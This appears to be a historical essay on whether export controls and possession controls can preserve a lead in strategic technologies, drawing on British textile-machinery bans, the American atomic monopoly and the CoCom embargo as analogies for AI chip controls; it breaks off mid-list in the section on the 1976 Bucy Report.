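# Can a lead in strategic AI be preserved? Lessons from nuclear, machine-tool and computer controls

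## Possession, embargo and lead time defined

A strategic technology is one that gives the countries that have it a military or economic advantage over those that do not. Governments have long tried to keep such technologies from their rivals. England banned the export of stocking-knitting machines in 1695. The United States guarded the design of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and during the Cold War it and its allies restricted what their firms could sell to the Soviet bloc. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Rivals have often obtained guarded technologies eventually, but delaying them by a few years can still make the controls worthwhile.

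The United States sought a relative advantage in the Cold War. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023) describes the aim as maximising the military, economic and technological power of the United States and its allies compared with that of the communist countries. The policy could therefore succeed even if a rival advanced every year, so long as the United States and its allies stayed ahead. *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, a Phenomenal World essay on Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of these controls, describes the goal as "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union.

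### Holding a technology and refusing to sell it

Possession control means physically holding, or keeping secret, the materials, machines or designs that a capability requires or, for AI, the files that make up a trained model. An embargo bans the sale of listed goods or know-how to named countries, or requires a licence for it. Know-how is the detailed practical knowledge of how to design and make a product, as distinct from the product itself and the science behind it. The Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon in 1976, relies on this distinction.

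Governments usually use both controls at once, so the two are easy to confuse. Securing a design does not stop a firm from selling a rival the equipment to build its own version. An employee can also leave with the design in his head despite a ban on sales.

Philadelphia saw both kinds of failure within ten years, and Joseph Hague was involved each time. He sailed from Liverpool in May 1774, when British law already forbade the export of textile machines. By 1775 he had built the first spinning jenny known in Philadelphia, a machine that spun many threads at once. Apparently no machine had crossed the Atlantic, and Hague built the jenny from what he knew. In 1783 someone got a spinning mule, a newer machine that could spin finer yarn, out of England despite the embargo. This made no difference, because Hague could not put the mule together. David Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology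 Transmission to the United States*, takes the mule's fate as evidence that new machinery was of little use at first without a mechanic who already understood it.

### Monopoly, lead time and added delay

A monopoly exists when only one country, or one alliance, has a capability at all. Lead time is the interval between the leader's first possession of a capability and the rival's possession of the same capability. Every monopoly that ends leaves behind a lead time, namely however long it lasted. Neither term says anything about causes. For that one needs the added delay, the part of the lead time that the control produced:

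added delay = lead time with the control − lead time there would have been without it

Suppose a rival would need four years to match a new weapon without controls and six years with them. The lead time under controls is six years, and the added delay is two. Crediting the controls with all six years would overstate their effect threefold.

Now suppose the leader fields a new generation every two years, and the rival's lag stays the same for each one.

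| Year | Leader has | Rival has, with controls | Rival has, without controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | generation 1 | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | generation 2 | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | generation 3 | nothing | generation 1 |
| 6 | generation 4 | generation 1 | generation 2 |
| 8 | generation 5 | generation 2 | generation 3 |
| 10 | generation 6 | generation 3 | generation 4 |

From year 6 onward the rival is three generations behind, although no single monopoly lasts more than six years. The gap in generations is the six-year lag divided by the leader's two-year interval between generations. Without the control the lag would be four years and the gap two generations, so the control adds one generation to the gap.

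The lead can shrink or disappear if the leader slows down or the rival learns to work faster. If the leader stops after generation 4, the rival draws level in year 12, however well the embargo works. If the leader instead stretches its interval to three years, the gap shrinks to two generations. If the rival takes one year less for each generation than for the one before (six years, then five, then four), it has generation 5 by year 10 and trails by one. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the lag holds, which needs its own evidence in each historical case.

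The delay that a control adds is also hard to measure. A historian can calculate the six years from two dates, but the four years are hypothetical and can only be estimated by comparison with countries the control did not cover, with goods that slipped through it, or with the rival's own records of what held it up. A small error in that estimate matters a lot. If the rival would actually have taken five and a half years without the control, the control added only six months. The added delay could even be negative, because a rival that cannot buy a product may start making it sooner than it otherwise would have.

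### Licences, other sellers and the ability to use what one gets

Most modern embargoes work through licences. A seller checks whether its goods need one and, if so, applies to a government office, stating what the item is, who will receive it and for what purpose. The office grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. For most American commercial goods, that office is the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a guide by the think tank IAPS, describes several triggers for the licence requirement on chipmaking machines. The machine may be on a list, or the buyer may be on one, as the Chinese company Huawei is. The exporter may be shipping an unlisted machine to a firm likely to make advanced AI chips with it. A Japanese manufacturer may also need an American licence to ship its own product to China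 if it made the product using American technology, software or tools.

Governments license such goods case by case instead of banning them, largely because so many are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. A fast computer, for example, can forecast the weather or simulate a warhead. A complete ban would end the civilian trade too, so officials have to judge the buyer and the purpose, which are harder to inspect than the goods.

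Even a perfectly enforced licence system binds only the sellers under it. Foreign availability means that the target can buy an equivalent item from a supplier outside the control. Where it exists, the embargo mainly moves the sale to another seller. Foreign makers of satellites and encryption products once won customers by advertising their goods as "ITAR-free", meaning free of the American arms-export rules, according to CEPA's *H200 a Perspective on Export Control Failures*, a Washington think tank piece strongly critical of such rules.

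Absorption is a country's ability to put acquired technology into production, spread it and improve on it. Where absorption is weak, a long lead can survive a leaky embargo. The Soviet Union got round Western controls through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons about China from that experience, argues that the Soviet Union fell behind for reasons other than a failure to obtain key technologies. If that is right, a large part of the Soviet lag belongs in the unaided figure, and the added delay was smaller than the lag suggests.

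### Britain's machines and the people who built them

Britain used both kinds of control on its textile industry for more than a century. Jeremy counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, covering textiles, metals, clocks, glass, pottery and mining among other trades. The rules on workers were possession control, exercised through the people with the know-how. The rules on machines were an embargo, broader than the modern kind because it applied to every foreign country. A notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, extended penalties to anyone loading cotton, iron or steel machinery on a ship not bound directly for a British or Irish port. It covered parts, models and plans as well as whole machines, made captains liable, and promised half the forfeited money to whoever brought the suit. An Irish act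 of 1785 hints that legislators thought the valuable knowledge lay more in workers than in tools. Luring a textile worker abroad carried a £500 fine and a year in prison, while exporting the tools carried a £200 fine and the loss of the equipment.

The rules on workers often failed. French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at meal or closing times, and offered high wages. Some of the men they hired later returned to England for newer machines and more recruits. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship in the English mills, left in 1789 disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service. Jeremy adds that Slater decided to leave after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a premium to another machine-builder. In January 1790 he inspected a Rhode Island firm's spinning machinery and, according to EBSCO's *Slater's Spinning Mill*,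 told the partners it was unworkable. They had equipment and money but lacked someone with Slater's training.

James Dunlop, a Glasgow cotton spinner who had toured American mills, told the Select Committee on Artizans and Machinery in April 1824 that, with some exceptions, they were about thirty years behind Scotland's. He wanted the controls kept to preserve lead time, not a monopoly. He had no doubt that foreigners who were denied British machines would learn to build their own, but said, "Still I would keep them back for a while." He thought that by the time the Americans had mastered Britain's current machines, Britain would be well ahead again.

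Other dates give a much shorter lead. James Hargreaves patented his jenny in June 1770, and in April 1775 a Philadelphia magazine published the design of one by Christopher Tully that already improved on it. That is under five years. The difference lies partly in what one counts as possession. A first working copy can come quickly and general use very slowly: of the 5,728 spindles around Philadelphia whose type Jeremy could identify in 1820, only 820 were on mules, thirty-seven years after the first mule arrived. (Some of this was choice, since spinners of coarse cotton yarn preferred other machines.)

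Even if Dunlop's figure of thirty years is correct, it does not measure the effect of the laws, because he attributed the American lag to expensive labour, coal and iron, and above all to a lack of skill. He thought the emigration law was ineffective because he had met his own former workmen in America, who had got there by posing as farmers or labourers. The machinery ban may have had more effect, since American mill owners told him they would order English machines if they could get them but did not think it possible. The laws therefore probably caused some of the lag, but we cannot tell how much from his evidence.

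In the 1770s one mechanic could remember how to build a whole machine. By 1824 the making of spinning machinery had split among specialists, of whom Jeremy lists six, from the spindle maker to the tin-man. Witnesses before Parliament in the 1820s no longer agreed on what a foreigner needed to copy the machines. Henry Maudslay, the leading London engineer, thought the French could copy the new ones from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that even a model was not enough and that foreigners would need a full-size machine. Jeremy suspects that Maudslay was judging by his own workshop, and that foreigners could not work from drawings until they too had the precision metal-cutting tools he had developed. If so, much of the skill that had once left with emigrants was now built into machine tools, the machines that make other machines.

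The British Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate from 1824 but kept the ban on exporting textile machinery in customs law until 1843. For those nineteen years, Britain maintained the embargo on machinery but had given up possession control over its workers, who could take their knowledge abroad. James Stuart-Wortley, supporting repeal in 1843, pointed out that tools could be exported, so foreigners could make the banned machinery themselves. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a study of the Board of Trade's records, finds that the policy grew steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce.

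Licensing did not make the export ban effective. The Board of Trade could permit particular exports, and its president, William Gladstone, described the results to the Commons in August 1843, in a speech printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Exporters shipped machines in pieces under a single permission, and customs officers could not tell whether the pieces matched it. If officers seized some, nobody else wanted them, so the owner bought them back for very little and exported them again. The list of banned articles covered old and clumsy machines but left out valuable new ones.

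Foreign availability had grown in the meantime. Belgian makers exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and an average of £146,000 a year in the five years before the debate. Gladstone blamed the ban, though he was arguing for his own bill and Belgium might have built an industry anyway. He had stronger evidence in a petition from British machine-makers, which reported that Zurich firms stopped making cotton machinery once Britain began licensing its export. Flax machinery was still banned, and Zurich buyers said they would turn to France and Belgium if they could not safely order it from Leeds. The petitioners wanted the business, but if they were telling the truth, the embargo had helped foreigners build a machine industry that open sales would have prevented, and the added delay for that capability was negative.

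Gladstone also estimated how much the ban still raised foreign manufacturers' costs. When they depended on smuggled English machines, they had paid about 50 per cent more than their British competitors. Now they could buy foreign-made machines of equal quality for 20 to 30 per cent more. Carriage and import duty on legal British exports would offset most of that difference, so repeal would save them perhaps 5 to 10 per cent on a machine. Opponents of export had themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods. The ban was therefore raising a foreign rival's costs by between a quarter and a half of one per cent. This calculation holds only for machines that foreign makers could already build equally well, and the flax spinners, who had resisted repeal two years earlier, evidently thought theirs could not yet be matched abroad.

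Charles Hindley, the member for Ashton, a spinning town, argued that the export ban could be enforced if Parliament stopped relying on the custom-house. He said it could instead require makers to hand in a list of every machine they built, since the workmen and the whole district always knew when one was for export. Parliament repealed the ban without trying his proposal.

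## The American atomic monopoly, 1943 to 1955

The United States in the 1940s had a much better chance of controlling a technology by keeping physical possession of it than Britain had with its spinning machines. The atomic bomb had one maker and one customer. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it with British and Canadian help, kept its main plants on government land, and the uranium they needed came from a few mines. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to tell any third party about the work without each other's consent.

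The monopoly began with the American test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and ended with the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a lead time of four years and six weeks.

### Ore, secrecy and the 1946 Act

Leslie Groves, the army general who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to secure uranium for his own plants and keep it from rivals. In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy up uranium and thorium, another possible fuel. According to the reference article *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the Trust bought 3.44 million pounds of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo in 1944. By 1947 Groves had put $37.5 million into an account outside the usual auditing.

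Groves, the chairman of the Combined Development Trust, reported on its position in a secret letter of 3 December 1945, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945). The Trust's share depended heavily on which ore one counted.

| Uranium ore | Trust countries | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current output of countries already mining it | 97% | 3% |
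| Large lower-grade deposits fit for early commercial mining | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits, ten years or more ahead, if cost is no object | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |

The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, describes the 97 per cent figure as a share of the world's known uranium, but Groves's letter applies it only to current output. Output in 1945 was a poor guide to how much uranium a determined government could mine, because hardly anyone had looked for it when its main use was as a yellow pigment. A rival also needed only a small share. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons, and the Trust had bought about seventeen times that weight of ore from the Congo in a single year.

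Groves conceded that nobody could control all of the world's uranium. He thought the Soviet deposits would stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", and Stalin did disregard them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), a history in the CIA's journal, reports that American ore was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. Soviet workers therefore had to process 25 to 50 times as much rock for the same amount of metal. By 1946 they were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about. The Soviet Union could also get uranium from Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia, once Nazi Germany's main source, and from the mountains of Saxony in its occupation zone.

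Congress wrote the wartime secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) and control of the plants that made it. Nearly all information about making fissile material or atomic weapons became "restricted data", and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Officials could not exchange even information about the industrial uses of atomic energy with another government until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

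Congress made no exception for Britain, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Roosevelt had privately promised Churchill full cooperation after the war, but few of the legislators who passed the Act knew of the promise. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, complained in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that the president had negotiated without advice from the Americans who had studied the matter. Britain had also let the United States take all the Trust's wartime uranium, and British members of the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the partnership, warned in 1945 that this would leave their country without a reserve.

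The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It might have wanted one anyway, but the Act had removed the main alternative, which was to keep sharing nuclear information with the United States.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The monopoly's value depended on how long it would last. Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) on 29 November that a nation working in complete secrecy would probably need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter". A nation working openly, with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, would need five to seven years, probably seven. He included Switzerland for its precision machinery. When the chairman, Brien McMahon, asked whether this was a pure guess, Groves agreed that it was a guess but said nobody had a better basis for one. He added that the true figure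 might be 40 or 50 years.

Groves's estimates implied that withholding help would delay the Soviet Union by thirteen years, taking the likelier figure from each range, but the entire American lead turned out to be four years.

Others gave much shorter forecasts. Gordin collects many of them, and Time's *World War III Preview* includes one by Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate at General Electric who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945. The CIA's estimates appear in Steury's history and in a July 1948 memorandum to Truman from the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

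| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Implied date of Soviet bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 2 years | 1947 |
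| Irving Langmuir | 1946 | 3 years | 1949 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | mid-1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | at least 4 years | 1952 or later |

Langmuir predicted the right year. Only Vandenberg's guess was too short, and by April 1946 he had changed it to "not more than five years". The CIA repeated its mid-1953 estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. The National Security Archive found that CIA analysts repeated it again in September, three days before Truman announced the test. The earliest date they had considered remotely possible was ten months after the test.

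Gordin notices that the people with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest forecasts. Groves knew about the Trust's highly classified hold on uranium and how hard the plants had been to build and run. He told the senators that the "real secret" lay in preparing the material, not in the work at Los Alamos. More than 10,000 subcontractors had supplied the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. At least half of what they supplied had required special know-how, some of which took American industry more than eighteen months to learn.

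Groves was largely right about how hard it would be for the Soviet Union to build a bomb. Gordin agrees that ore and heavy industry held the country back more than physics did. But Groves wrongly assumed that it would pursue the bomb as an ordinary government might, within what a ruined economy could afford. In November 1945 he told senators that he knew of no country making a determined effort. Stalin had already started a crash programme in August under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria. He could divert money from civilian needs to pay for it and take factories from Eastern Europe to equip it. The physicists who predicted five years had mostly judged how fast Soviet scientists could master the physics. Their estimate was closer than Groves's partly because Stalin's methods made up for the industrial problems they had underrated.

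The CIA's error is harder to excuse, because it had good evidence and set it aside. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in producing uranium metal, and the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of it a year. Steury says the shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. In June the analysts accepted that it seemed to be building two large reactors, but their figures for Soviet ore, taken from pre-war geological surveys, were too low to feed them. They kept the ore figures and concluded that the programme was going badly. (Those same figures credited the Soviet Union with 514 tons of uranium oxide already in hand, about five times what Groves had called the minimum stock.)

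The analysts also assumed that Western restrictions on selling equipment to the Soviet project were working, so they forecast that it would take longer. Steury dates these restrictions to April 1946 and credits CoCom, the Western embargo body, but CoCom did not exist until 1949, so the restrictions must have begun as national measures. By July 1948 the CIA had accepted that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1955 but did not change its predicted date for the first one.

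### Why the Soviet project was fast

The simplest help the Soviet Union received was the knowledge that a bomb would work. Steury calls this advantage "incalculable", and Groves made a similar point to the Senate, saying that the choice of technical route mattered less now that everyone knew the Americans had succeeded. The Smyth Report, an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth that the government published in August 1945, helped further. Groves told the senators that it contained only science that others already knew or could easily deduce. But he had approved its release, so he was not a neutral judge, and foreign planners could learn from it which ways of making bomb material had been worth the money. Britain and France could read the report too, so neither its publication nor Hiroshima can explain why the Soviet Union built a bomb before they did.

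Unlike France, the Soviet Union had help from espionage. Its agents inside the Manhattan Project included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, and for its first test it largely copied the American plutonium bomb. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which would mean that espionage saved it roughly two to three years. That estimate may be too high if Groves was right about the bottleneck, since a stolen design is useless without plutonium. In that case, espionage must have helped mainly by allowing engineers to avoid mistakes in the plants.

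German resources helped ease the Soviet uranium shortage. Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the Nazi government, was producing it at Elektrostal, near Moscow, by 1946, with his old team, calcium from Bitterfeld and ore from Joachimsthal. Soviet search teams had also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, reportedly said that this find saved about a year. If so, the ore shortage was delaying the Soviet project, and the Trust deserves some credit for the shortage. Steury also claims that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, which is very hard to believe because the Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

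The British scientists at Los Alamos, one of whom was Fuchs, came home with much of the information he gave Moscow, and Britain had its own claim on Congo ore. Yet Britain took five years and nine months from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, while the Soviet Union took four years. The difference is probably due to how much each government was prepared to spend, which American controls could not affect.

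One can put rough limits on the delay that the controls added. The Soviet crash programme took four years. Gordin says that the Manhattan Project took three and a half and that no country has ever been faster. If the Soviet Union would have matched that pace without any controls, the controls added about six months. Groves also told the Senate that, with full authority and what he knew by then, he could rebuild everything from nothing in about two years. If the Soviet Union could have matched that, the controls added about two years, but this estimate is generous because Groves was assuming American industry. Both estimates count from August 1945, so they leave out any delay from wartime secrecy, although Stalin's spies had told him about the project well before then.

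### Proposals to trade the lead for international control

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought the length of the monopoly mattered less than whether the Soviet Union would be a willing partner when it ended. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he described the monopoly as a "momentary superiority" that might last four years or twenty. He wanted to approach Moscow directly, after talking to the British, and offer to stop making bombs and lock up the existing ones if both governments accepted the same limits. He admitted that this might let the Soviet Union start production "a little sooner", but he thought it more dangerous to negotiate with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", which would make the Russians more suspicious and drive them to work harder.

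*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported him and pointed out that the offer did not include the secrets of production. That April, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) had argued instead that if the United States continued to lead, it would be much safer and the chances of peace much better.

Stimson's argument about Soviet effort came too late to test, because Stalin had ordered the crash programme three weeks before the memorandum. American conduct that autumn could not have caused the programme, though it might still have affected what Stalin would accept in return for stopping it.

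Groves told the senators that inspection alone would not catch countries that cheated on an agreement. Inspectors would have to go into every factory and look at every blackboard, and he could not imagine a capable inspector who would forget which country he belonged to. Civilian atomic power would make the problem worse, because its plants would produce material for bombs.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 offered a way round this. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson produced it with a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, on which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the main scientific voice. They proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material, leaving only safer activities to national governments. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what such a plant was for, because any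 government running one would be breaking the agreement. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would know that others could do the same, and everyone would have perhaps a year's warning before it had bombs.

The United States would give up its monopoly in stages under this scheme, keeping its bombs until the authority was working. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments first banning and destroying atomic weapons and discussing control afterwards. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan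 went no further without Soviet agreement.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews the explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. That belief was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and admit foreigners early on, while the United States gave up its bombs last. Even then, the Americans would have kept their know-how. If the agreement collapsed, they could have rebuilt in perhaps two years, while the Soviet Union would still have had to learn how to build a bomb. Gromyko's proposed sequence had a similar flaw, since the United States would have disarmed with no means of checking what Beria was doing.

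Probably no order of steps would have satisfied Stalin, who had good reason by then to expect a bomb of his own. Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Some researchers have revived the idea of international ownership for AI.

### What four years of monopoly bought

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The government has since declassified its year-end totals. The Soviet figures are later estimates by American researchers.

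| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

The United States caused some of the delay itself. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that he was losing key people every day because Congress had not decided who would run atomic energy, and that Los Alamos lacked housing for the families of the scientists it needed to keep. The Atomic Energy Commission did not take over until January 1947. That spring Lilienthal, its first chairman, told Truman how small the arsenal was and that none of the bombs was assembled.

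The United States began producing weapons in quantity only as its monopoly was ending, so its advantage of about twelve to one in 1955 came mainly from production after 1949. It could have gained that advantage without ever having a monopoly. The advantage was also less reassuring than its size suggested. Groves had warned the senators that it would do the United States no good "to be a few steps ahead" if a rival close behind had enough bombs. Measuring a lead by generations or by numbers misses this danger, since a country can trail by two thousand warheads and still destroy cities, whereas trailing by three generations in computers means having worse computers.

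The bomb did not give American diplomats much leverage. Stimson had already concluded that the United States could not use it to force political change inside the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket. During the monopoly the Soviet Union completed its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain in July 1948, but the ones he sent were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade.

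The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe. This can't be confirmed, and Steury reports that CIA analysts consistently thought an attack unlikely. Soviet leaders also tried to weaken any deterrent effect. In November 1947, nearly two years before the first Soviet test, Molotov announced that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". When the Soviet Union did have a bomb, its leaders said nothing, which Gordin attributes to fear that the Americans would attack before they could build a stockpile.

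Some people in the West wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or at least threaten to. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any power it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a power's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should tell the Russians to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have their cities razed. All three argued that the monopoly would end, that a war afterwards would be far more terrible than one before, and that the West should therefore confront the Soviet Union while only one side had the bomb.

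The military case for preventive war was weak. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon reported on a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the United States had possessed at the end of 1948. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill up to 2.7 million people. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still overrun much of Western Europe. Even after a victory, the United States would have needed an occupation or permanent inspection to stop the Soviet Union from restarting its bomb programme.

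Groves had told the Senate that enforcement would require the United States to be ready for "aggressive war" as soon as a country obstructed inspectors, and that he did not believe Americans would ever go to war because someone had kept an inspector out of a city. Truman rejected preventive war on principle, and in September 1950 he called it a weapon of dictators. Forecasts of a long monopoly probably made it easier to refuse, since an official who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had no need to decide in 1948. The Soviet Union was about to have its own bombs by the time the United States had enough to make preventive war a serious military option.

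### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test pushed Truman to seek a second lead. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from the fusion of light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had recommended against developing it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to invite other countries to join the United States in renouncing it. In 1952 Bush urged the government to postpone the first test and seek an agreement with Moscow before either side had a hydrogen bomb, but the government went ahead with the test.

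On 1 November 1952 the United States tested a device that yielded more than ten megatons, about 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, but was far too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union tested what it called a hydrogen bomb on 12 August 1953, but that bomb yielded only about 400 kilotons and was of a different type. The Soviet Union tested a true equivalent on 22 November 1955.

The second lead lasted nine months by the Soviet definition of a hydrogen bomb and just over three years by the stricter one. Counted from March 1954, when the Americans first tested a design they could turn into a usable weapon, it lasted about twenty-one months. By every count it was shorter than the first lead, although espionage probably helped the Soviet Union less this time, since Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, five years before the Americans found the approach that worked. But by 1952 the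 Soviet Union had its own mines, reactors and trained staff, so it did not have to build an industry first. A Soviet crew dropped the 1955 weapon from an aircraft, which the United States did not do with a hydrogen bomb until May 1956.

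## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1985

In 1949 the United States could still lock up the designs and materials for its bombs, but not computers, machine tools or telephone equipment, which private firms made for sale. Firms in Western Europe could make many of these products too, so the American government needed its allies to join an embargo to keep them from the Soviet Union. That year Congress passed the Export Control Act, which let the president restrict American exports. The United States and its allies also founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, so that European firms would not take the orders American firms had to refuse.

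### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to seventeen. The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in Paris to agree lists of goods that members would not sell to the bloc. The trade economist Bown (2023) notes that they met in secret and that their decisions had to be unanimous. The lists included computers and software, telecommunications, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment.

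CoCom could not punish anyone. Each government applied the agreed lists through its own law, licensed its own exporters and decided whether to prosecute offenders. The laws differed, and some countries could control products but not technical data, so a firm there might legally sell the drawings of a machine it was not allowed to export.

The allies treated China more harshly than the Soviet bloc. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, they set up a related body, ChinCom, with a longer list of controlled goods. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the China embargo as punishment for Chinese aggression, whereas CoCom was meant for a long competition with another superpower. Britain dropped the extra restrictions on China in 1957, and other members followed.

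The CoCom lists grew and shrank with governments' fears. During the Korean War, American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy" and pressed their allies to restrict much more than military goods. The members cut the lists in 1954 and again in 1958. By the 1960s they had settled on a narrow embargo, which Lind and Mastanduno think worked reasonably well.

During the détente of the 1970s, members got round the lists by asking for exceptions. A government could ask the others to let it sell a listed item if it could show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. Members made thousands of such requests a year. The United States made many of them itself, which made other members' requests hard to refuse. One American request was for precision grinding machines that probably helped the Soviet Union improve its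 missile guidance. Some members stopped asking and sold listed items without approval.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 reversed the trend toward looser controls. Soviet units went in with trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment that officials had considered harmless. The United States then urged its partners to tighten the lists, even for personal computers in ordinary commercial use.

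### The Bucy Report

In 1976, while exceptions were multiplying, a Pentagon task force proposed a different way of choosing what to control. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force. Other members came from companies such as General Electric and McDonnell Douglas, from the Defense and Commerce Departments, and from the CIA. Their report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy Report and made lead time the stated objective of export controls.

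The task force set up subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than anything else the United States could sell. But the licensing office appeared to give every application the same attention, whether a firm wanted to ship a product or teach a customer to make one. The office received more than 200 applications a day, including 20 to 25 for exports to communist countries. It settled only seven or eight of those 20 to 25 within three weeks.

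The task force therefore ranked exports by how much they taught the buyer:

1. Complete sets of design and manufacturing information, with substantial teaching. A country that received these could match current American practice fairly quickly and then build on it.
2. Manufacturing, inspection and test equipment, with only the instructions needed for a particular product. This would not explain why the product or the process worked, but it might let a country with a good technical base produce in quantity.
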